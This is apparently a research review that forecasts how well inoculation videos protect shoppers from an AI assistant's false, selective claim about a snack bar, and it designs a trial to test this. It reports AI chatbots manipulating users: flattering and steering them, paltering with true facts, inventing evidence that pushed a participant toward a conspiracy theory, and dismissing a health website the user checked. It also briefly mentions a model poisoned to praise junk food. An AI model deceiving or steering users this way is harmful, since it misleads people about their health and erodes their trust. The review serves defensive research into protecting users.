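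Players had 42% lower odds of doing what the chatbot wanted. If half of the control group had gone along with it, about 37% of the players would have, with an interval of roughly 26% to 49%. Neither the players' self-rated knowledge of AI nor their trust in it explained the difference. Players were also less likely to donate to Save the Children, so Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the game may make people more resistant to persuasion of any kind. In the hotel task, players rated the chatbot as more truthful than the control group did (6.17 compared with 5.31 out of 7), even though it was steering them. Learning how models work may therefore make people more confident in an untrustworthy assistant.

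In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026) compared a briefing before a chat with alerts during it. They asked 150 US adults to plan a trip to Paris and research a presentation with a chatbot that used manipulative techniques at set points. It flattered users, favoured a brand and, in one case, encouraged them to indulge in high-calorie food because they were on holiday. A second model monitored the chat. In two of the groups, when this model detected manipulation, a cartoon dog barked and an on-screen question prompted the user to think again.

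| Treatment | Steered suggestions that people followed |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing plus a writing exercise | 59.3% |
| Alerts that users could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Alerts that required a written reply | 63.0% |

Only the dismissible alerts differed significantly from no treatment. The briefings are the closest of these treatments to the cherry-picking video, and their results are more promising than the significance tests suggest. With 30 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit, and it cannot show whether alerts work better than briefings. The alerts mattered most where users could check the facts. Half of the untreated group chose a hotel with a worse rating and a higher price than its rival, compared with 13% of those who saw dismissible alerts.

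Participants could also flag any message they thought was manipulative, but 80% flagged none of the manipulative ones. The group with dismissible alerts resisted more but did not flag significantly more. A forecaster should not take a failure to report manipulation as proof that the video had no effect, or assume that someone who spots manipulation will resist it.

Alerts have an advantage when the assistant has no visible motive, because the monitor warns users who would not be suspicious on their own. But this monitor checked for manipulative styles, and its verdicts differed from the script on about 6 of every 28 messages. It might not flag a calm, false account of an oat bar.

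### Trust in wrong advice about health

People readily act on what chatbots tell them about their health. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a national trial with 6,474 participants, in which up to 79% followed a chatbot's advice on health, careers or relationships after a 20-minute conversation. The rate was above 60% even for high-stakes recommendations. These figures do not separate good advice from bad, so they may mostly show people sensibly following good advice.

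The forecast requires the difference between people's trust in accurate and inaccurate health advice. The experiment by He and colleagues comes closer to measuring this, since participants judged correct and incorrect answers about pictures they could not see, but the questions were not about health. The shopper would probably find it hard to tell accurate advice from inaccurate advice, since the same assistant would give both in the same tone.

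General trust in AI only weakly predicts who will be misled. In the trip-planning study, people who trusted AI more followed more of the steered suggestions, but the correlation was 0.22, so trust explained about 5% of the variation. The researchers measured trust after the chats, so a helpful conversation may have raised it.

### Lowering the forecast for an unsuspected source

The cherry-picking video uses an advertiser as its example, whereas the assistant seems to have nothing to gain. The video should still have some effect, because the shopper doesn't need to suspect anyone to notice that the answer leaves out the sugar, but the part of the effect that depends on suspicion will be weaker.

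No trial measures how much of the video's effect depends on suspecting the source, so the correction has to be a guess with its assumptions stated. Suppose that half of the effect does, and that an assistant arouses half as much suspicion as someone who writes a misleading post. The video would then lose a quarter of its effect, and the forecast would fall from 4 points to 3. The forecast would be 2 points if the assistant aroused no suspicion, and would stay at 4 if it aroused as much as the writer of the post.

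A different treatment would justify a higher estimate. If shoppers read Orchinik and Rand's general warning just before the assistant's answer, a 25% to 50% reduction would cut a 20-point belief shift by 5 to 10 points. That range assumes that a warning works as well on a claim about food as on a political argument. It also comes from experiments in which the model was used to persuade people. The assistant ordinarily isn't, and the same warning would appear above its correct answers. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot had instructions to rely on facts and evidence, yet its influence still halved when people knew its aim, so people may discount sound arguments along with unsound ones. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also point out that the effect could fade as users get used to the notice. If it does, a single-conversation trial would overstate the benefit to someone who sees the notice every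 day.

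## Checking whether the message shows the signs people were taught to spot

The 3-point forecast assumes that the cherry-picking video teaches people to spot a sign that appears in the assistant's answer. Such lessons usually cover signs like emotional language, fake experts and false dilemmas (presenting only two options when there are more). These signs are common in viral posts, but an assistant's calm, false description of a snack may contain none of them.

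### An answer with few warning signs

Suppose the assistant's full answer about the oat bar reads: "This is a whole-oat bar with almonds and dried fruit. The oats release their energy slowly, and the almonds add protein. The fruit provides fibre and vitamins. The portion is modest, so the bar is a sound choice for the afternoon." The bar's first ingredients are sugar syrup and palm oil. The wrapper shows almonds, but the bar contains almond flavouring but no almonds.

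| Sign that inoculations teach | In the assistant's answer? |
|---|---|
| Emotional language | No, the tone is calm throughout |
| False dilemma | No |
| Fake expert | No, although the shopper may treat the assistant as an expert |
| Conspiracy theory | No |
| Naturalistic fallacy | Barely, in the mention of whole oats and fruit |
| Cherry-picking | Yes, but only someone who wonders about the other ingredients will notice |

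Someone who had watched the video on emotional language, or played *Bad Vaxx*, would find almost nothing to object to in this answer, but it is wrong in several ways. One premise is false, because the model mistook the picture on the wrapper for the contents. The answer includes only facts that favour the bar. Its conclusion that the bar is healthy rests on a few nutrients, although a food can provide fibre and still be mostly sugar.

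The cherry-picking video covers the selective facts and, less directly, the inference from a few nutrients. An omission is harder to spot than an emotional word because it isn't on the screen. Viewers of the video already know that a milkshake contains sugar, but the shopper has to ask herself what the assistant left out, and in the planned test she sees only the front of the wrapper. The video doesn't help her with the almonds, because the assistant invented them rather than selecting a true fact.

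People also infer unstated benefits from a single nutrient without prompting. *Front-of-pack images can boost the perceived health benefits of dietary products*, by Delivett, Klepacz and colleagues, cites a 2018 study by Fernan, Schuldt and Niederdeppe on product names such as "protein bar". People assumed these products also contained more fibre and iron. The shopper might therefore credit the oat bar with benefits that the assistant never mentioned.

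### When the reasons do not support the conclusion

An untrained reader might still notice that fibre doesn't make a bar healthy. The best evidence on this is an experiment by Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, first released as a preprint in 2024. Of its 1,199 American participants, 589 judged news headlines and 610 judged trivia. Each rated 20 statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw feedback from an AI system and could then revise the rating. Some participants saw only a label, "This is true" or "This is false", while others also saw an explanation. About half of the feedback was deceptive.

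The trivia results are doubtful. The preprint's example labels "The black box in a plane is black" as true and the explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are orange. The published version, *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), reports results only for the 589 people who judged headlines.

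A wrong label alone raised belief in false headlines by an estimated 0.71 points, and a deceptive explanation added another 0.32, or about 18 and 8 points on the shopper's scale from 0 to 100. This rare direct comparison between a false narrative and a wrong one-word label suggests that the label accounted for most of the increase in belief. The explanations came from a version of GPT-3, a model family OpenAI introduced in 2020. Current assistants write much better explanations, so 8 points could be too low an estimate for them.

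Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed ratings more than honest ones did. That doesn't necessarily mean lies are more persuasive, because people may already have leaned towards the right answer, leaving honest explanations little to change.

The researchers then separated logically valid explanations from invalid ones, counting an explanation as valid if its truth would guarantee that the label was right. For false headlines, belief was 0.35 points lower after an invalid deceptive explanation than after a valid one (p = 0.02), a difference roughly as large as the increase that explanations had produced. For true headlines that the system called false, validity made no significant difference. The preprint's text describes the 0.35 as an increase in belief, but the coefficient is negative and the published version corrects the wording.

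This is encouraging, because "it has fibre, so it is a sound choice" is an invalid argument and these participants had no training. But each headline had only one deceptive explanation, so the valid and invalid explanations came with different headlines, and some headlines may have been easier to doubt. The analysis also treated each person's 20 ratings as independent, which can make a result look more certain than it is.

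The gap in the oat-bar answer may also be harder to notice than the gaps in GPT-3's explanations. Many people already believe that foods with fibre are good for them, so they may supply the missing step without noticing. The false premise also makes the logic better, because calling the bar a sound choice would be reasonable if it really were mostly whole oats, almonds and fruit. A shopper who checks only whether the conclusion follows would find little wrong, so lessons in logic would not protect her from a model that misdescribes the product.

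In the experiment, scores on a test of cognitive reflection, which measures whether people question their first answer, made no significant difference to the effect of deceptive feedback. People who said they knew more about a headline's topic believed false headlines slightly more after a deceptive explanation. *Eroding the Truth-Default* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) cites earlier work on a related task, telling human writing from machine writing, in which readers relied most on how smoothly a text read and least on whether its causes and effects made sense.

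### A false conclusion from true facts

Selective facts can mislead people even when almost every sentence is correct. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed it with a model randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory, and rated their belief again.

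| Model | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change in belief when it argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without its safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to argue accurately | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

In the first two experiments, the models raised belief about as much as they lowered it, but large changes were more common toward the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. Newer models have since replaced all the models used in these experiments.

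Like the shopper, the participants had not made up their minds. They had a clearer warning sign than she does, because inoculation games teach people to be wary of conspiracy theories. Yet those who heard arguments for the theory rated them as stronger (4.11 out of 5) than other participants rated the arguments against it (3.84). Participants also considered the two kinds of chatbot about equally unbiased. None of them had been inoculated, so the experiments cannot show whether training would have helped.

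In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues tested a simple safeguard by telling GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Among its checkable claims supporting the theories, the share that were clearly false fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, and its effect on belief fell by about two thirds. Part of the reduction came from the 14.8% of conversations in which the model stopped supporting the theory. But even when it did argue for the theory, its effect was still 64% of what it had been without the instruction.

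It did this by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context, which researchers call paltering. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief in the theories still rose by 10.7 and 11.5 points in the first two experiments and by 5.1 in the third. The oat-bar answer uses the same method, praising the fruit and omitting the syrup. A shopper who checked its claim that fruit contains fibre would find it true.

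In the fourth experiment, when told to promote a theory, GPT-5.2 argued against it in 62.5% of conversations and refused in another 15.6%. Belief in the theory fell by 14 points in that group. The other three models mostly complied, but GPT-5.2's behavior is good evidence that a developer can build a model that resists an instruction to mislead.

Corrections also worked. After the first experiment, participants who had heard arguments for a theory were told that the model had misled them, then had a second conversation in which its false claims were rebutted. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. The researchers measured this immediately, so the result doesn't show how long the correction lasted. They also had a record of each conversation and knew which claims to rebut, whereas a shopper who puts the oat bar in her basket usually gets no follow-up.

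### When the model misreads the picture

An instruction to be accurate can help only if the model can detect that what it is about to write is false. GPT-4o could do this because its training data included enough about well-known conspiracy theories. The model that misreads the oat bar as containing almonds cannot, because its answer is consistent with its misreading, so the instruction gives it no basis for changing that answer.

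The same applies to the altered photograph of the acne drug. A model that mistakes the drug for a prenatal supplement and tells a pregnant woman it is safe is accurately describing the product it perceives. Refusal fails for a similar reason. GPT-5.2 could recognise a request to promote a conspiracy theory, but "Is this healthy?" is a harmless question, and nobody has asked the model to deceive anyone. Costello and colleagues used no images, so they did not test this limit, which is inferred from how the safeguards work.

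There is some evidence that general instructions to reason carefully do not fix models' errors about images. *Do Vision-Language Models Understand Visual Persuasiveness?* (Park and Kim, 2025) asked models, including GPT-5, whether the image persuasively supported the message in each of 562 pairs. Human raters had agreed on the answers. The models answered yes too often, particularly when the image contained an object that the message mentioned. Asking them to reason step by step about such objects could make the bias worse. They did better when told to treat the object as one cue to interpret in context.

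Judging whether a picture is persuasive differs from judging food, but the mistake is much like treating a picture of almonds on a package as evidence that the product contains almonds. This suggests that a developer might get further with a specific instruction, such as to treat pictures on packaging as advertising and to say when the ingredients are not visible, than with a general instruction to be truthful. The specific instruction would address the false premise in the oat-bar answer, but it would do less against a model that an attacker had poisoned to praise junk food even when it recognizes the food correctly.

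### The photograph as evidence

The shopper's photograph may also affect her directly. In Newman, Garry and colleagues (2012), *Nonprobative photographs (or words) inflate truthiness*, students had a few seconds to judge each claim. Some claims came with a "nonprobative" photograph, meaning one that proves nothing about the claim. Some students judged whether celebrities they hardly knew were alive, and others judged whether the same celebrities were dead. A photograph of the celebrity at work made students more likely to accept either claim. A short description of the photograph had a similar effect.

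Zhang, Newman and Schwarz (2021), in *When photos backfire*, compare two explanations. A related picture may make a claim easier to process, and people may take that ease as a sign that the claim is true, as they do when a claim is repeated. Alternatively, people may treat the picture as tentative evidence. A remark from an earlier pilot test fits the second explanation. One participant, who was shown a photograph of macadamia nuts and told that they belong to the same evolutionary family as peaches, agreed because "they kind of look like peaches". The shopper could reason the same way from the oats on the wrapper.

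Several experiments have found the effect with products. In Brittany Cardwell's studies of invented wines, people were more likely to call a wine named "Yellow Rick" excellent when a photograph of a haystack (a rick) appeared beside its name (Victoria University of Wellington, 2015). Cardwell's thesis, *Non-probative Photos Promote the Truth of Positive Claims*, reports that photographs increased belief in positive claims about the wines but not in negative ones.

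Delivett and colleagues tested packaging, which is closer to the oat bar. They designed labels for fictional supplements, some with a health-related image such as a heart. In the first experiment, with 546 adults in Italy, Romania and the UK, the image raised ratings of the product's benefits from 6.17 to 6.55 on a 10-point scale. The third experiment, with 306 participants, also varied whether the written description matched the image. The image raised perceived benefits from 5.46 to 6.05 (about 7 points on a scale from 0 to 100) when the description matched, but lowered them from 6.15 to 5.64 when it didn't.

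The picture of almonds matches the assistant's sentence about them, so each could make the other more convincing. The shopper may also later misremember where the claim came from. Delivett, Farrow and colleagues (2022), in *Front-of-pack health imagery on both 'healthy' and 'unhealthy' foods*, found that people falsely remembered reading claims that the images had only suggested.

But the effect of photographs depends heavily on the experiment's design. Newman, Garry and colleagues found in *Truthiness and Falsiness of Trivia Claims Depend on Judgmental Contexts* that related photographs raised belief only when the same person also judged claims without photographs. In two experiments with 301 people each, some participants saw photographs with every claim and others saw none. The effect disappeared, and the combined estimate was close to zero with a fairly narrow interval. The supplement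 experiments also compared each person's ratings of products with and without images.

An independent attempt to repeat the effect also failed. *The effect of nonprobative photographs on truthiness persists over time* (2013) had reported that it lasted 48 hours, but *A Picture Corrects a Thousand Words* found no effect among 98 people, either immediately or after 48 hours. A sample of that size could miss a small effect. The second study did find that photographs helped when they accompanied feedback about which statements were correct, so a picture of the ingredients list might make a correction of the oat-bar answer more useful.

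The shopper is judging one claim about one bar, with a picture in front of her the whole time. She resembles the participants for whom photographs made no difference, so a forecaster should not predict a larger belief shift just because a photograph is present. The experiments do not show what happens when a text points to the picture and interprets it, as the assistant does with the almonds. In the planned test, both groups see the same photograph, so any such effect, like that of repetition, should barely change the difference between them.

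### When the user can argue back

All the calculations so far concern a single answer, but the shopper could reply, "Aren't these bars full of sugar?" Unlike an advertisement, the assistant can respond, and it might write that the fibre slows the sugar's absorption or that a small amount before exercise is useful. The counterargument she learned through inoculation would then start a longer argument, in which the assistant can always give another reason.

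McGuire's students faced a fixed attack and never had to defend the refutations they had read. A person who has learned one reply to one argument could quickly run out of replies in a chat.

The conversations in Costello and colleagues' experiments contained 35 claims on average, about 12 of which were checkable and concerned the participant's theory. One participant began 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. GPT-4o agreed with each of the participant's worries and invented evidence for them, and the participant's confidence rose to 99%. It fell to 10% after the corrective conversation. The researchers chose this case as an illustration, and it is much more extreme than the average.

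They did not compare a conversation with a single message, so their results don't show how much the tailored replies contributed. In the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, GPT-4o's written policy messages had an effect of 9.74 points, not far below that of a conversation with GPT-4o about a conspiracy theory. The topics differ too much for a fair comparison, but these figures give no reason to assume that conversation multiplies the effect of a false narrative.

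Objecting can also help the user. If the model made an ordinary mistake, the question about sugar might lead it to revise its answer or request a photograph of the ingredients. If it misread an altered picture, it will probably support its answer with more reasons that fit the wrong product. Danry and colleagues imagine a case where a user checks an assistant's claim against a public health website, and the assistant replies that the website's information is too limited. A user who let the assistant judge the other source would lose much of the benefit of checking.

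A forecaster should therefore apply the estimate only to a single answer from the model, with no follow-up questions. For an open conversation, the average effect of inoculation could be smaller or larger, and the range around it should be wider on both sides.

### Teaching the technique or refuting the claim

The cherry-picking video addresses only some of the answer's faults. No study has measured how much each fault contributes to the belief shift, but suppose that the selective facts and the inference from a few nutrients produce two thirds of it, and the false description of the bar produces the rest. If the video works only on the first part, the forecast falls from 3 points to 2. It would stay at 3 if the answer described the contents correctly but left out the sugar. It would be close to zero if the video had been about emotional language. Real users would also have to think of the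 lesson unprompted, which people in the social media feed experiments mostly failed to do.

Trainers could instead teach signs better suited to AI systems. *Can LLMs Persuade Humans with Deception?* (Yeo, Jin and colleagues, 2026) contains a taxonomy of the deceptive strategies that language models use, which could supply examples. Users would still struggle to spot an invented ingredient, because nothing in the wording shows that it is false.

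Fact-based inoculation avoids this difficulty. A shopper who has read that this bar is mostly sugar syrup and palm oil doesn't need to recognise any technique to reject the claim about almonds and notice that the sugar was left out. The older experiments that Banas and Rains pooled usually inoculated people on the issue under attack, so their average of 0.43 standard deviations, or about 11 points on the shopper's scale, is a reasonable starting point. Reducing it by the same proportions as before for a day's delay, an undecided user and an unsuspected source leaves about 5 points. This is more than twice the forecast for the video, although it relies on older trials of messages by human writers.

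The advantage depends on someone foreseeing the claim. A shop sells thousands of products, and an attacker can choose one that no public warning covers. Even if someone foresees the product, the assistant may use a new argument, such as praising the bar's protein when the message rebuts only praise of its oats. In McGuire's single-session experiment, refutations gave almost no protection against new arguments unless students also read reasons in favour of the original belief. The message should therefore state how much sugar the bar contains as well as rebut the expected praise.

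A compromise is to refute a kind of claim instead of a claim about one product. The message could explain that snack bars with oats, fruit or nuts on the wrapper are often high in sugar, and that ingredients are listed in order of weight. Whoever writes the message only has to predict that an assistant may praise a sugary snack for its wholesome ingredients, which is easy. The drawback is that shoppers may also doubt correct praise of a bar that is mostly oats and nuts, unless they read the ingredients list.

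## Working out a forecast and designing the trial that would test it

The planned oat-bar test shares some conditions with the human trials behind the inoculation estimates and lacks others.

| Condition in the human trials | Snack example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone sees the whole inoculation | Holds | Participants watch the full video |
| Someone asks for a rating | Holds | Participants rate the bar, though nobody asks whether the answer is manipulative |
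| People read a fixed message and cannot reply | Holds | The test ends after one answer |
| Both groups have met the claim equally often | Holds | Random assignment evens this out on average |
| The rating follows the inoculation immediately | Fails | The test takes place a day later |
| People have a view to defend | Fails | Nobody in the test has eaten this bar |
| The source has a visible motive | Fails | The assistant appears to gain nothing |
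| The message shows the sign that people learned | Unknown | The answer leaves out the sugar, but viewers may not notice an omission |
| Inoculation works equally well against AI and human authors | Unknown | No published trial appears to have inoculated people and then varied only the author |

The delay matters because 35 of the 42 studies Lu and colleagues pooled measured the outcome immediately. The other failed conditions and the uncertain match between lesson and message have already lowered the forecast from 5 points to 2.

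### Assumptions and results

A forecaster also needs to know how far the false answer moves people without inoculation. The 20 points used so far came from an invented example, and experiments have found shifts closer to 10 points. In Gallegos and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o's policy messages moved readers by 9.74 points, and Orchinik and Rand's control groups moved by 8.42. Neither figure concerns food, and the second has an interval from 0.5 to 16.3 points, so the real shift for the oat bar could be much larger or smaller.

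The calculation below makes these assumptions:

- The false answer raises the average rating of "this bar is a healthy everyday snack" by 10 points out of 100 among people without inoculation.
- Individual belief shifts have a standard deviation of 25 points.
- Each person reads one answer, once, and cannot see the ingredients.
- A percentage reduction found for political attitudes or book choices also applies to belief about a food.
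- Inoculation removes the same number of points whether the false answer moves belief by 10 points or by 20.
- The three corrections (for the undecided user, the unsuspected source and the partly matching lesson) multiply together and do not change over a month.

| Case | Points removed | Points remaining |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 10 |
| Warning just before the answer, if the political result carries over (48%) | 4.8 | 5.2 |
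| Warning and labels, if the bookshop result carries over (14%) | 1.4 | 8.6 |
| Inoculation a day earlier (d = 0.2), uncorrected | 5 | 5 |
| Inoculation a day earlier, with the three corrections | 2 | 8 |
| Inoculation a month earlier (d = 0.1), uncorrected | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Inoculation a month earlier, with the three corrections | 1 | 9 |

The bookshop figure has to be adjusted for chance because the study measured a choice. People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time. Under open persuasion, the rate was 41.2 percentage points above that, and the warning and labels cut this excess by about 14%, to 35.5 points. Using the chatbot with neutral descriptions as the baseline instead gives the earlier figure of 17%, which would leave 8.3 points.

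Much of the gap between the two warning results comes from expressing the political one as a percentage. Measured in points, the political warnings removed an average of 2.06. Subtracting that from 10 leaves 7.9, fairly close to the bookshop's 8.6.

The forecast for the planned test is that the video will remove 2 of the 10 points, with an 80% chance that the true effect is between 0 and 5. The upper end is the uncorrected inoculation effect. The weakest assumption is that inoculation removes a fixed number of points. If it removes a fixed share instead, the earlier forecast of 2 points out of 20 becomes 1 out of 10.

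Reducing the discernment forecasts in the same proportion gives a rise in AUC of about 1 percentage point and a loss of about 1 point of belief after each true answer.

### Why the repetition effect cannot simply be added

Suppose the shopper reads the claim again a week later. Ye and colleagues estimate the effect of repetition at 0.37 standard deviations, which multiplied by 25 is about 9 points. Adding these 9 points to the 10 would be a mistake, because the two standard deviations measure different things.

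In a typical repetition experiment, each person rates dozens of claims, and researchers compare the person's average rating for repeated claims with their average for new ones. Averaging cancels out much of the noise in single ratings, so these averages vary less from person to person than ratings of one claim do. The same difference in points therefore produces a larger effect size, because it is divided by a smaller standard deviation.

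*Introducing the Truth Effect Database (TED)* (Lesche and Stump, 2026) presents individual ratings that show how much this matters. The current version covers 56 studies with 12,002 participants, who rated about 63 statements each on average. An analysis based on people's averages gives a repetition effect of 0.70 standard deviations, which is higher than 0.37 partly because it isn't corrected for publication bias. In the experiments that used rating scales, repetition added only about 8 points out of 100. Multiplying 0.70 by the 25-point standard deviation for a single claim would give a prediction of 17.5 points, more than twice as much.

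The repetition effect also varies widely between people in the database, with a standard deviation of about 10 points. If it follows a bell curve, about one person in five believes a claim slightly less after seeing it again.

The forecast should therefore express the effect of repetition in points. The earlier allowance of 3 points for one extra encounter would bring the shopper's total shift to 13 points without inoculation and 11 with it.

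### Two videos and two sources

To test the forecast, researchers would randomly assign adults to watch either the cherry-picking video or an unrelated video of the same length. A day later, they would randomly assign each person to read the false account of the oat bar either as an assistant's answer or as a stranger's social media post. Comparing the four groups would show whether the video works and whether it works better against a human author.

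Both sources must use exactly the same words. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) instead compared human and AI persuasion on immigration by having some participants watch a human advocate on video for 30 to 60 seconds and others text with a chatbot for up to 500 seconds. That design can show which experience is more persuasive, but it cannot separate the effect of the author from the effects of time, format and the chance to reply. At the end of the oat-bar trial, participants should also say what they think the author stood to gain, which would show whether they suspected the stranger more than the assistant.

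Each participant would also read three true accounts of other snacks, two favourable and one unfavourable, in random order with the false one. Most of what people read would then be true, as it is with a good assistant. At least one of the favourable true accounts should be as short and selective as the false one. If every true account mentioned sugar and the false one did not, participants could identify the false one just by checking for that word. Including a brief, accurate recommendation also tests whether the video makes people doubt good advice.

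Participants would rate each snack before and after reading about it, then choose to keep the oat bar, another snack or a small sum of money. The sum needs a pilot test. When Salvi and colleagues offered two dollars in place of a book, almost everyone took the money, so they reduced the offer to one dollar.

A month later, participants would rate the oat bar again, which would show whether the false belief had lasted. They would then read a new false account of a different snack, which would show whether the protection had lasted. Some participants should take only the later test, because being tested helps people remember the lesson.

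### Harmless products and debriefing

Delaying the measurement would leave people with a false belief for a month, which is ethically defensible only if the belief can do almost no harm. The bar should be an invented brand that no shop sells, and none of the accounts should concern medicines, pregnancy or allergens. Researchers should exclude people with diabetes, relevant food allergies or a history of eating disorders.

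The bar must exist for the choice to be real, so the researchers could put an existing bar in an invented wrapper. Anyone who chose it would see the full ingredients list before receiving it and could swap it for something else.

Consent is also difficult because a form stating that some of the information will be false would forewarn participants and make both groups more suspicious. If an ethics committee approves, participants could instead agree to let the researchers withhold some details until the end.

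The debriefing should explain which statements were false, why they were misleading and what the bar contains. A label such as "disputed" would probably not be enough, since labels had almost no influence on the repetition effect in the review by Ye and colleagues. Telling participants at the end of the first session that a claim was wrong reduced the effect by 1.12 standard deviations, although this figure comes from an exploratory analysis of only seven results. Participants should rate the oat bar again after the debriefing so the researchers can correct any remaining false beliefs. People who leave the study early should receive the same explanation by email.

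### How many people to recruit

For a comparison of two equal groups, the usual formula is:

n per group = 15.7 / d²

The 15.7 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 is the threshold for statistical significance at the 5% level, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d. Detecting an effect of 0.2 requires 392 people per group.

Testing whether the video's effect differs by source requires twice as many people in each of the four cells, because the researchers must compare two differences, each with its own sampling error, and this doubles the variance.

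| Question | Size to detect | People per cell | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the video work against one source? | 0.2 (5 points) | 392 | 784 |
| Does its effect differ between the sources? | 0.2 (5 points) | 784 | 3,136 |
| Does it work against the assistant, if the forecast is right? | 0.08 (2 points) | About 2,450 | About 4,900 |
| Does its effect differ between the sources by a smaller amount? | 0.1 (2.5 points) | 3,136 | 12,544 |

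The corrected forecast of 2 points is only 0.08 standard deviations, so a trial with 392 people per group would probably miss it. Researchers might then conclude that the video does not work, although the result would be consistent with the forecast.

The design with 3,136 people is a reasonable compromise. It gives 1,568 people for each video when the two sources are combined. The forecast effect is 2 points for the assistant and about 2.7 for the stranger's post, if people suspect the stranger as much as they suspected the writers of misleading posts in earlier trials. The trial would have roughly a 74% chance of detecting the average of these two effects. Its estimate of the difference between them would be uncertain by about 3.5 points either way, so it could detect a large effect of the source but could not confirm the forecast difference of 0.7 points.

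The forecaster should also allow for sampling error when predicting the published result. With 784 people per cell, the observed difference for the assistant could easily be a point or two away from the true effect, so the range of 0 to 5 points for the true effect becomes about −0.5 to 5.5 points for the published result.

A pilot study should check the standard deviation before anyone fixes these numbers. If individual shifts have a standard deviation of 16 points instead of 25, detecting a 2-point effect takes about 1,000 people per group instead of 2,450.

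The product choice also needs a large sample. If half of the control group picks the oat bar, detecting a fall to 45% takes about 1,560 people per video, and the combined groups would be just large enough.

If a quarter of participants miss the session a month later, the trial has to start with about 4,180 people. Uneven dropout between groups is more worrying, because the people who stay may differ from one group to another. In Orchinik and Rand's second experiment, 7.9% of the control group dropped out after random assignment, compared with 10.3% and 11.6% of the warned groups. Researchers running the new trial should report how much the result could change under different assumptions about the missing people.

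### Errors that distort a result

Some errors in inoculation studies are easy to recognise from the published report.

| Error | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Only false items | The results give no ratings of true items, even if the methods section mentions some |
| Raters who never state their own belief | The outcome is a score for a text, such as its coherence or tone |
| Ceiling effects | Average ratings are close to the top of the scale and many people give the highest mark |
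| Simulated participants | The study has a vast number of ratings, but a language model produced them |

The first error can happen even when researchers collect the right data, as when one report on *Bad News* left out the ratings of three true tweets. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game*, a separate test that did include true tweets, found that the game changed response bias but had little if any effect on discernment. It also notes that players may have used the rating scale more strictly without believing the tweets any less. In the oat-bar trial, the choice of snack would help to distinguish stricter ratings from a change in belief, because using the scale more strictly should not change which snack a person wants.

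The Shadowcast raters scored coherence but did not say what they believed, which is one example of the second error. *Proactive Defense* (Volkova, Dupree and colleagues, 2025) is a more confusing example because it calls its outcome "inoculation effectiveness". In its system, one language model identifies the persuasion techniques in a text and another rewrites the text to remove them. Automatic tools then score features such as sentiment, empathy and moral language. These scores may help an editor, but they do not measure whether a reader became harder to mislead.

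A ceiling effect could hide a benefit of inoculation in the oat-bar trial. If people rate the bar 90 out of 100 on average after seeing only the wrapper, the false answer can raise that average by at most 10 points, leaving inoculation very little to prevent. The opposite problem, a floor effect, arises when hardly anyone wants the bar at first. The pilot should find a bar that people initially rate near the middle of the scale.

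### What simulated participants can show

Language models can answer questionnaires in the role of people at little cost and without needing a debriefing. Guo and colleagues used simulated adults to rate 2,000 false claims, many of them written with guidance on persuasion, because they did not think it appropriate to show so many to real participants. Their study also allows a rare check of simulated adults against real ones, since both received the same full briefing and judged claims from the same collection.

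| Ratings from 1 to 7 | Simulated adults | Real adults |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in true claims without the briefing | 4.03 | About 5.1 |
| Effect of the briefing on belief in true claims | +0.66 | About 0 |
| Effect on belief in false claims | −0.62 | −0.23 |
| Effect on the gap between them | +1.29 | +0.23 |

The simulation predicted the direction of the effect and correctly suggested that the briefing would help most with unfamiliar claims. But half of the simulated improvement came from greater trust in true claims, which did not happen among real people. A human trial planned from the simulated effect would recruit about 22 people per group, whereas detecting the effect that Guo and colleagues observed in people would take about 700. Their groups had 140 to 155, which helps explain why their result was not significant.

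Different models can also produce opposite results. When Guo and colleagues taught the persuasion strategies without the reminder that a persuasive claim can be true, GPT-4o-mini's gap between true and false claims widened by 0.84 points, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's gap narrowed by 0.44 points on claims for which it reported no factual basis. *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (2026) reports that language models simulating people's susceptibility to misinformation also overstate attitudes and fail to account for social networks.

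Simulations of repetition have the same problem. In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, four small models played social media users scrolling through five feeds of four tweets each. One tweet appeared in every feed. Each model then rated the repeated tweet and three new ones from 1 to 7.

| Model | Effect of repetition on truth rating | Equivalent on a scale from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.01 | 17 points |
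| Gemma-3-4B | +0.98 | 16 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.10 | 2 points |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 (not significant) | −1 point |

The average for people in the Truth Effect Database, about 8 points, lies between these results, though most of those people had seen each claim only once before. Qwen2.5-7B also rated the repeated tweets more important, by an even larger margin, so its response was not specific to truth. The researchers recommend Gemma-3-4B as the closest match to the human effect. But choosing a model because it reproduces a known human result doesn't guarantee that it will predict an unknown one.

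The study's 336,000 ratings are also less informative than they seem, because repeated runs gave practically identical ratings, even at a setting meant to make the models' answers vary. Rerunning the simulation therefore doesn't add the kind of variation found between people.

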